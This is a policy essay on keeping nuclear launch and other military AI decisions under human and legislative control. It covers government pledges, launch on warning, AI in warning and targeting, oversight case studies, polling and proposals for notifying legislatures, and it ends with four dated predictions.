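Patriot batteries can fire automatically, and armies let software suggest whom to attack. Launching a nuclear weapon is the one decision that several democracies have publicly promised to leave to people. The promise requires little of them, because nobody has seriously proposed giving the decision to a computer, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. Governments have been much vaguer about what a machine may do in the minutes before a president decides.

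### What governments have promised

The article collects the American, British and French wording. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) adds the understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima on 16 November 2024. The list also includes two American texts, one enacted and one proposed.

| Commitment | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human stays "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Executive policy |
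| British defence policy, 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI the systems contain | Executive policy |
| Joint statement by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Diplomatic pledge |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two leaders |
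| US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | No AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Proposed law |

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It is a recommendation, so it does not legally bind even the states that voted for it.

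The Senate draft would be the first outright ban in American law. Liang recounts that members of both parties sought one in 2023. But on 14 July 2026 a vote to begin debating the whole defence bill failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is unclear whether December's compromise bill kept the ban.

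A ban would matter even though no president has asked for an automatic launch system. A new administration can drop the 2022 policy by publishing a different posture review, but it would need Congress to repeal a law.

The proposed law is narrower than the policy, however. The Senate text covers only the decision to launch, while the 2022 American and joint statements also cover actions that inform the decision, which could include judging whether an attack is under way. If Congress enacted the law and a later president withdrew the 2022 policy, the United States would still have a firm rule about the launch decision, but perhaps no rule about the steps that inform it.

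### The steps before the decision

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight ways the participants thought AI could enter nuclear systems: research, monitoring, advice to leaders, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing forces. A ban on automated launch decisions would mainly affect directing forces. The participants thought using AI in research was less risky, but using it to advise leaders could pose extreme risks.

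Four tasks shape what a president can decide, and all are finished before the president's seven minutes begin. Warning systems detect a possible attack, and officers then assess whether it is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Planners have already prepared the options, and targeting specialists have chosen what each option would destroy.

Software could do all of this and still leave the final decision to a person. The Texas National Security Review article describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. The American and joint statements might rule out such a chain, since they refer to "informing" decisions, but they don't define which actions are critical or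 what the person in the loop has to check.

In November 1979, a training scenario ran on the live warning system and caused a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains all the signs of one. Someone had to look beyond the data to recognise the mistake.

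This may be too pessimistic. According to the National Security Archive, warning satellites and other sensors helped to disprove the alarm. An AI connected directly to those sensors might have noticed that they had detected no missiles, but one that got its data from the contaminated computer would not have. Having an independent second source therefore matters at least as much as whether a person or a machine compares the two sources.

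### Launch on warning

Warning and assessment matter so much because the United States keeps the option of firing its silo-based missiles before an attack hits them. Strategists call this launch on warning or launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as launching after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands.

Officials argued over the practice in secret for two decades. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show how little time they thought they had. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites later extended this to nearly 30 minutes for missiles fired from the Soviet Union. But a 1970s study by the company McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes for sending, decoding and carrying out a launch order. Blair, who was on a launch crew at the time, said crews needed three minutes at most.

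Submarines could attack much faster. In 1981 Pentagon analysts examined a case in which attacks on the American command system began 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. They found that no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. Even a president who decided instantly might have been too late. The Reagan administration responded by trying to make its command and communications more likely to survive, rather than automating the decision.

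Some of the strongest critics of launch on warning worked inside the government:

- In 1969 an analyst on the National Security Council staff reported that half the initial warnings from one type of radar were false. He expected a new satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year.
- In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary known as a hawk, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis.
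- In 1978 Pentagon analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".
- In autumn 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" and that the planned strike would mostly hit empty Soviet silos. He wanted the option cancelled. His memorandum probably went no further than his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski.

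The false alarm came a few weeks after Odom wrote. The war plan had included the option since 1 October.

Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported the option as a deterrent. To be deterred, Soviet leaders only had to believe that the United States might launch early, so several administrations kept their intentions ambiguous.

That ambiguity also made the policy hard for Congress to examine. When opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launch on warning as an alternative in 1969, the White House wanted to dismiss it as "dangerous and irresponsible". The next year the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said he hoped no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy. In the mid-1970s the air force proposed demonstrating the capability by firing a Minuteman in response to a satellite warning. An official supported the test but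 warned that it might "revive emotional responses in Congress", and the deputy defence secretary cancelled it. The Archive's account mentions no vote in Congress before the option entered the war plan.

George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, both criticised the reliance on rapid launch, but neither ended it. The promise to keep a human in the loop does not require ending it either, because a human still makes the decision when a president launches on a false warning.

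### Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, tried to extend the ban to one of the earlier steps. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch. But the Armed Services Committee left the targeting ban out of its draft.

Planners choose most nuclear targets long before a crisis, and a president with seven minutes to decide can realistically choose only among options that already exist. A ban on AI targeting therefore matters even when the launch decision is fast. If software had selected the targets, it would have determined how many people each option would kill and whether that option would hit the enemy's capital. Johnson and his advisers took years to correct the mistake about China in their instructions, even though they could read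 them. A flaw in a target list with thousands of entries might be harder to find.

Senator Gillibrand's bill also has gaps. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the senator's office, calls the nuclear ban an "absolute prohibition", but another section of the bill lists AI for nuclear target selection among the uses that need a senior official's written approval. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to reconcile the two. The bill also doesn't specify whether a program counts as selecting targets if it ranks possible ones for a person to choose from.

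It also would not ban AI from warning and assessment. Such systems would fall under the approval process if the defence secretary designated their use as high-consequence. The department would then have to test them, keep records and normally notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first using them in operations. The person responsible would need access to the information behind the software's recommendations, but only "to the extent technically feasible". That exception could be large, because engineers often can't explain why a machine-learning system reached a particular conclusion.

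### What players did when their command system was vulnerable

Governments make these promises in peacetime. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on a wargame with 580 players that tested how people might behave under pressure. Teams advised the leader of a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers ran four versions of the same crisis, varying whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to such an attack.

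Vulnerability did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers thought the greatest danger was overconfidence among teams that had the cyber weapon, which encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. But vulnerable teams, fearing a loss of contact, were drawn towards predelegation or automation. The same fear was one reason for Eisenhower's instructions.

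The game is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Players knew that nobody would die, and a team could propose automation without designing it, paying for it or defending it to a legislature. The study was about cyberattacks rather than modern AI, and predelegation and automation were a secondary finding. Still, the result suggests that leaders are most likely to weaken a promise of human control when they doubt that their communications will survive. Protecting those communications may therefore do more to preserve human control than restating the promise.

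### The case for some automation

Automation can also support human control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests using AI to predict when parts will fail, combine data from many sensors and help control access to weapons. AI might also resolve conflicting warning signals more quickly. If it shortened assessment by two minutes, a president with seven minutes to decide could have nine. In Gaza and Iran, armies seem to have used much of the time saved to attack more targets. A nuclear decision happens once, so the president could use the extra minutes to think, provided the procedure reserved them for that.

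At the Washington meeting, one speaker warned against treating every delay as waste. Slow human channels, including diplomacy, can give both sides in a crisis time to hold back. Faster assessment would do harm if it led officials to expect a faster answer.

The case for a broader ban rests on the limits of machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a warning system largely on simulations and tests. They could not be sure how it would respond to a real attack or an unfamiliar malfunction. Saltini and Pan add that current AI can invent false information, that enemies might tamper with it, and that operators might trust it too much or too little.

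A ban on all AI in nuclear systems would go too far, since it would rule out using AI to predict when a pump needs replacing. The Texas National Security Review article proposes a better test. Under it, a use is lower-risk if mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the results, engineers can measure performance, and operators can isolate the software when it fails. Maintenance usually meets these conditions. In assessing a missile attack, mistakes could have large consequences and people have too little time for review, so AI should at most provide a second opinion, and people should be able to see the original sensor data. The Federation of American Scientists also warns of "function creep", in which software approved for a modest task gradually takes on more sensitive ones.

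### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose that governments agree on a maximum acceptable chance of accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and judge every combination of people and machines against it. This limit would replace arguments about whether a human is in the loop. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation, and it has increasingly let companies decide how to meet its safety goals.

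To estimate the risk, analysts would list the events that could start an accident, such as a false missile warning caused by software. They would multiply each event's yearly frequency by the chance that every safeguard fails, then add the results.

Suppose a false report of an attack occurs once every ten years, and three safeguards stand between it and a launch: a second warning system, the operators and the president's advisers. If each fails independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million, and the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 1 in 10 million. But if the operators see only the software's conclusion and accept it half the time, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000, even though there is still a "human in the loop."

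The weakness of a 1 in 10 million limit is that nobody knows the real risk of an accidental launch. Even if that risk were 1% a year, 60 years without an accidental launch would still be slightly more likely than not, so the historical record can't show that the limit is being met. Analysts would have to estimate how exhausted officers and a frightened president would behave, and safeguards that seem independent might fail for the same reason. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find it impossible to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

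A civil reactor also has a regulator that can inspect it and shut it down. No outside body has that power over nuclear command, and a defence ministry could choose assumptions that kept its system under the limit. Congress could require an independent team with access to classified data to make the estimate and report it to the armed services committees. An agreement with China would be harder to check, because inspectors can't easily tell what a computer program does and its owner could disguise it.

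Governments could also respond to the calculation by changing their forces instead of their software. If the United States retired its silo-based missiles, or decided never to launch them on warning alone, a false alarm would no longer force a president to choose within minutes. That would reduce the risk from both human and machine errors.

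## What the cases share and how far they predict

Congress is considering a ban on automated nuclear launch before any president has asked for that power. Legislators, judges and voters have seldom gotten involved that early. The table compares the nine cases on four questions. "Outsiders" are people outside the executive and the armed forces.

| Case | Did outsiders know at the time? | Could they change it? | Did they? | Did the change hold when speed mattered? |
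|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's nuclear instructions | A few legislators and reporters knew parts | Not without the text | No | No outside change to test |
| Locks on American nuclear weapons | In Europe, yes; on Minuteman, Congress had a misleading picture | Yes | In Europe, yes; elsewhere the executive acted mostly by itself | Unknown; many locks came too late for the crises of 1962 and 1974 |
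| Nuclear release in Britain and France | Of the French president's authority, yes; of British deputies and commanders, very little | In law, yes; in practice, not without the terms | No | No outside change to test |
| Hijacked airliners | United States: that the power existed, but not its conditions. Germany: the whole law | Yes | United States: no. Germany: yes | Untested |
| Aegis and Patriot | The automatic modes were no secret, but few outsiders asked about them | Yes, by law or budget | Hardly; the services made most changes | No outside change to test |
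| AI-assisted targeting | Israel: little until the press reported it. United States: the software, but not how officers used it | Israel: not while the order was secret. United States: yes | Not so far | No outside change to test |
| The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | The text, but not which weapons had passed review | Congress could | It required reports but set no limits | Untested |
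| The 2026 dispute over Claude | Yes, once the talks broke down | Congress could; the company could only refuse to sell | Not so far; a Senate draft would | No outside change to test |
| AI and nuclear launch | The promises, but little about the software | Congress could | It enacted a statement of policy and considered a ban | Untested |

Outsiders clearly changed a delegation in only two cases. Pressure from Congress led to locks on American weapons in Europe, and German judges struck down the defence minister's power to have airliners shot down. In both cases, the outsiders knew the delegation's terms while it was still in force. In most other cases, they knew that an order or a system existed but not its terms, or learned the terms after people had died. More changes came from inside the executive, such as Johnson's revision of the nuclear instructions in 1968 and the air force's new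 Minuteman codes in 1977.

The last column contains no clear success. None of the limits that outsiders won has yet been tested in the kind of emergency it was written for. The cases are therefore much better evidence of who finds out about a delegation than of whether a limit holds when a decision must be made quickly.

### Five explanations

In these cases, outsiders' success did not consistently depend on being able to inspect the weapons. Inspection seems to have helped the Joint Committee on its tour of Europe, but the German judges succeeded without it, working from the text of a law and the testimony of people who flew aircraft. Access would not have helped much with Minuteman, because its code panel looked like a working lock. The 9/11 Commission had better access than almost any other outside body, yet the executive still decided the rules for shooting down airliners.

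In both successes, the delegation appeared to break an existing law. The committee could cite the ban on foreign possession of American weapons, and the German judges could rely on the constitution. But Israel's Supreme Court had set a demanding standard for targeted killings almost 17 years before the war in Gaza, and no court appears to have applied it to Lavender. Anthropic also found laws to cite, and two courts reached opposite results. A law helps only when people know enough to invoke it and a court or a president will act on it.

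Control of money explains very little, because Congress paid for every American system in the table and restricted few of them. Legislators often use the budget to buy more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $92 billion more than the Pentagon's discretionary request, for areas that included drones and defences against them. The Institute for Law & AI found nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's defence authorization act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Still, legislators can attach demands to the defence bill that the Pentagon wants every year.

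Public disasters lead to inquiries more reliably than to limits. The rules of engagement did not change after 290 people died on Iran Air 655. The European locks and the German judgment came without any accident involving the weapons or powers in question. A disaster can also push a government to delegate more. Bush gave two generals authority over shootdowns after the September 11 attacks, and Israel's military leaders loosened their limits on civilian deaths within hours of Hamas's attack. Both countries had just lost their own people, and their leaders wanted faster decisions.

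Perhaps outsiders can impose a limit on the armed services only when it barely reduces readiness. This explanation fits the order in which weapons got locks, since submarines were the hardest to reach and got them last. It fits the German ruling very badly, because the judges accepted that the state might be unable to stop an attack. It is also hard to test fairly, because the services usually estimate the loss of readiness themselves. The air force judged that loss acceptable for real Minuteman codes once the codes let it employ fewer crews.

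The combination of knowing the terms in time and having a legal basis for acting fits the nine cases best. But with five explanations and only two clear successes, some combination was bound to fit, so this one needs to be tested on a case outside the nine.

### A secret delegation in cyberspace

President Trump provided such a case in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which loosened the rules for Cyber Command, the part of the American military that carries out operations on computer networks. Under President Obama, the White House had coordinated offensive operations before they began. The Pentagon's top lawyer said the new memorandum allowed "the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense" for time-sensitive operations, according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. The memorandum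 predelegated authority over cyber operations, but not over lethal force.

John Bolton, the national security adviser, announced the change in September 2018 because he wanted adversaries to know about it. The terms stayed secret, which is roughly what Bundy had suggested to Johnson in 1964. The following February, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked to read the memorandum, and the White House refused. In Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump’s cyberwarfare directive* (2019), Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for cyber operations, said he could not recall the executive ever withholding such an important document. Langevin supported the looser rules but wanted to know how agencies would consult one another before an attack. He called the refusal "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by C4ISRNET's *Are Congress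 and the White House on a collision course in cyber* (2019).

Senators were less concerned. Mike Rounds, who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, told Roll Call that briefings had left him "very comfortable" and that he didn't need to see the memorandum. So the U.S. House of Representatives used its defence bill, *H.R. 2500* (2019), to demand it. The draft already had a section on notifying Congress when the defence secretary received delegated authority over cyber operations, and the House added the demand in July.

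Trump signed the final act that December, including the requirement to hand over the document. In a signing statement, the White House (2019) objected to several provisions that required notice to Congress before the president directed certain military or diplomatic actions. But members later read the memorandum. Langevin said the administration had taken more than 17 months to provide it, and that he was now more confident it contained the necessary checks. In 2022, after reports that President Biden was changing the approval process, Representative Mike Gallagher urged him not to change the memorandum because it let the Pentagon act quickly, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022).

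The episode supports only part of the explanation. Legislators of both parties knew that the order existed, but no disaster or inspection helped them learn its terms, and they needed a new law just to read it. Once they knew the terms, those who had pressed hardest did not demand tighter ones. Voters still had to rely on Langevin's account. Legislators who know an order's terms can object to them, but they may decide that the executive is right.

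Later, the government was more open about another cyber delegation. On 12 August 2026, Trump ordered a programme to let vetted companies disrupt criminal groups' networks under government supervision. Two days later, a law firm explained it to clients in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). The government may have been more open this time because criminal groups are a less dangerous audience than Russia or China.

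### What the evidence leaves out

Six of the nine cases are mainly American. The United States declassifies a great deal, so it may look more willing to delegate than it is. France may seem more restrained than Britain partly because historians know less about its emergency procedures. The nuclear cases don't include India or Israel, which are also nuclear-armed democracies.

The cases also exclude delegations that have stayed secret. Researchers spent nine years requesting Eisenhower's instructions before they received the first heavily censored pages. If another government delegated on worse terms and destroyed the papers, we could not distinguish it today from one that had never delegated. Public fights also leave more documents than quiet acceptance does, so the cases probably exaggerate how often outsiders get involved.

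Nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon without authority, and this is the hardest fact to interpret. Sound control, officers' restraint or luck may explain it. For about 15 years, Minuteman crews needed no outside code to launch, and British bombs had no coded locks. That nobody abused these gaps suggests the officers showed restraint. Nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe also still lacked locks during the Cuban missile crisis, but luck seems a more likely explanation for why nobody used their weapons without authority.

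None of this tests predelegation itself, because the attack that would have brought the instructions into effect never came. The years without unauthorised use are also weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of unauthorised use were almost 10% every year, 30 years without any would still happen about one time in 20.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear weapons were few, expensive and kept under special guard, so Holifield's group could learn a great deal about them by visiting some fifteen installations. A legislator can't do the same for thousands of cheap drones in trucks and shipping containers. More countries can also build drones than nuclear weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 deployed military systems from seven countries, including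 Estonia and Turkey, although some of these only advise commanders or depend on people to fire.

Software also makes inspections go out of date. The air force had to install new panels before Minuteman crews needed real codes, and anyone who compares the manuals can see what changed. But engineers could reprogram a drone overnight to attack different targets, between a committee's visit and its report.

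Machine learning makes it even harder to know what a weapon will do. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radars, uses simple tracking and behaves predictably. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that newer systems can fail under conditions a person would consider irrelevant. Software trained to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. A weapon trained for many landscapes may still do badly in the tropics if engineers tuned and tested it only in temperate Europe. Its performance may also drift after it enters service, without its operators noticing.

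A commander can reinterpret or withhold an order, as officers did on September 11, but a machine applies its criteria even if the object that meets them is a school bus. Most of the decision is therefore made when officials approve the criteria. Machines are easier to oversee than generals in this respect, because officials usually approve the criteria before an emergency, when outsiders have time to review them.

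Engineers can also test software more thoroughly than anyone could test a commander. They can run a targeting program through thousands of simulated battles, whereas nobody could test what a general in Germany would do after losing contact with Washington while his army was collapsing. Every copy of the same version has the same flaws, and one update can correct them in every copy or introduce new ones.

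Software's greatest advantage may be that it can log what it detected, what it recommended and who approved the attack. Tapes from the Vincennes showed investigators that the airliner had been climbing, although the crew remembered it diving. By contrast, the 9/11 Commission found no record of the telephone call in which Bush was said to have first approved the shootdown order. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. But logs help democratic oversight only if somebody outside the executive can read them, and the Pentagon has kept its findings on Minab from Congress for months.

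Finally, armies will use autonomous weapons often. No commander ever used predelegated authority to fire a nuclear weapon, so there are no cases to study, but armies can measure the error rate of a drone that flies every day. Each mistake will usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear one would. Governments will therefore have more chances to learn from mistakes, but each mistake will also be easier to overlook.

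The nuclear record is therefore more useful for predicting the politics of autonomous weapons than their accidents, because the same Pentagon will make the rules and will have similar reasons to keep them secret. Patriot is a much closer precedent for how machines fail and how crews respond.

### What voters accept

Public opinion could push legislatures to act earlier, but it is less hostile to military AI than campaigns against "killer robots" suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives average ratings for three of the uses in five of the countries.

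| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but it scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. These scores seem inconsistent with another result, in which Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The wording may explain part of the gap. The question about the autonomous system described a "defense system" attacking "enemy units" and did not mention civilians, and an attacking drone might have scored lower.

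People's general view of AI predicted their answers best. Respondents who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the six uses 0.45 points higher on average. A one-point increase in hawkishness was associated with an increase of only 0.17 points. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference to the combined score, though it was associated with lower ratings for the fully autonomous system.

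Respondents answered before the war with Iran and before the quarrel over Claude became public. More than a fifth of the Americans gave no rating for the autonomous system, so many people may not have made up their minds. The survey had no question about who should set the limits. Its results suggest that voters would accept a narrow restriction on autonomous killing, but give little reason to expect them to demand a restriction on the software that armies already use to recommend targets.

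### Deeks and the double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI makes national security decisions even harder to scrutinize. Classification already makes these decisions a black box, and AI adds a second one inside it, because even the officials who use AI often can't tell how it reached a conclusion. A committee that obtained the classified file might still find that nobody could explain the decision.

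Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI through a law modelled on the one for covert action. If members can't agree on that, she wants them to at least require reports. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, and hopes that allies and technology companies will act as further checks.

In the cases so far, secrecy has been a bigger obstacle to oversight than unexplainable software. Israelis could not debate the 20-civilian limit because the army hid it. The error at Minab was an outdated label, and Congress lacked the investigator's report. Unexplainable software will matter more when it makes a mistake that has no such obvious source.

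The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which helped get locks put on nuclear weapons, is a good precedent for the suggested joint committee. But it shared little of what it learned with the rest of Congress, so a new committee would need rules on what it could tell other members.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts some of the remedies. She points out that existing rules for notifying Congress assume separate, identifiable actions. Software that supports commanders may run continuously, so Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents it wants to hear about. She also thinks companies that promote military AI are unlikely to restrain the government. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was a partial exception, but the government punished the company and had other suppliers.

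### Telling a legislature within 72 hours

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specific proposal, though for autonomous cyber weapons rather than lethal ones. A government that authorised such a weapon for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee. It would have to identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had judged whether the harm was proportionate. The committee could question those officials in private, because a false story is harder to sustain under questioning than on paper.

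Few committees could legally receive such a notice. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and India, and found that only the American intelligence committees might qualify, and only for operations under intelligence law. Several of the laws that give committees access to secrets exclude particular operations in progress. These findings rest on the researchers' own reading of the laws. A language model that repeated the exercise matched only 53% of their entries exactly, though it also found just one body that clearly qualified.

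The congressional defence committees were not among the six bodies, but the defence secretary must already notify them within 48 hours of a sensitive operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. A similar rule covers sensitive military cyber operations, and the committees also receive quarterly briefings on offensive cyber operations.

The authors admit that their proposal has a loophole. As first described, the duty would depend on the government's own finding about who was responsible for the operation, so officials could avoid the duty by never making that finding. The authors would fix this by tying the duty to the authorization. They would also borrow a rule from Canada, where a minister who blocks a review of a current operation must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

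Notice within seventy-two hours comes too late to supervise a single Patriot launch, but it suits predelegation, because governments make that decision in advance. Eisenhower's instructions lasted for years, and Israel's order of 7 October governed weeks of bombing. A committee that heard of either within three days could have questioned it while it was still in force. For software that changes constantly, the Pentagon's directive already provides a useful trigger, because it requires a new review when changes to a weapon make the old approval inadequate. Congress could require notice of each resulting approval and each waiver.

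### Four predictions

If these patterns continue, the next few years should bring the following:

1. By the end of 2029, at least one European democracy will publicly allow a system to shoot down drones over its own territory in peacetime without a person approving each shot. Governments have often delegated defence first, and a drone has no passengers. The prediction fails if no government has announced this by then.
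2. Congress will not pass a law before the end of 2028 that sets a minimum check for targets recommended by AI, such as a minimum review time or a second source of intelligence. One such law would prove this wrong.
3. If Congress bans AI from the nuclear launch decision by the end of 2030, the ban will not cover software that detects or assesses an attack. A ban that included either task would refute this.
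4. The next time a democracy acknowledges that its weapon killed civilians or friendly troops after firing without human approval of the target, its armed forces will change their procedures before its legislature changes the law. The prediction fails if the legislature acts first.
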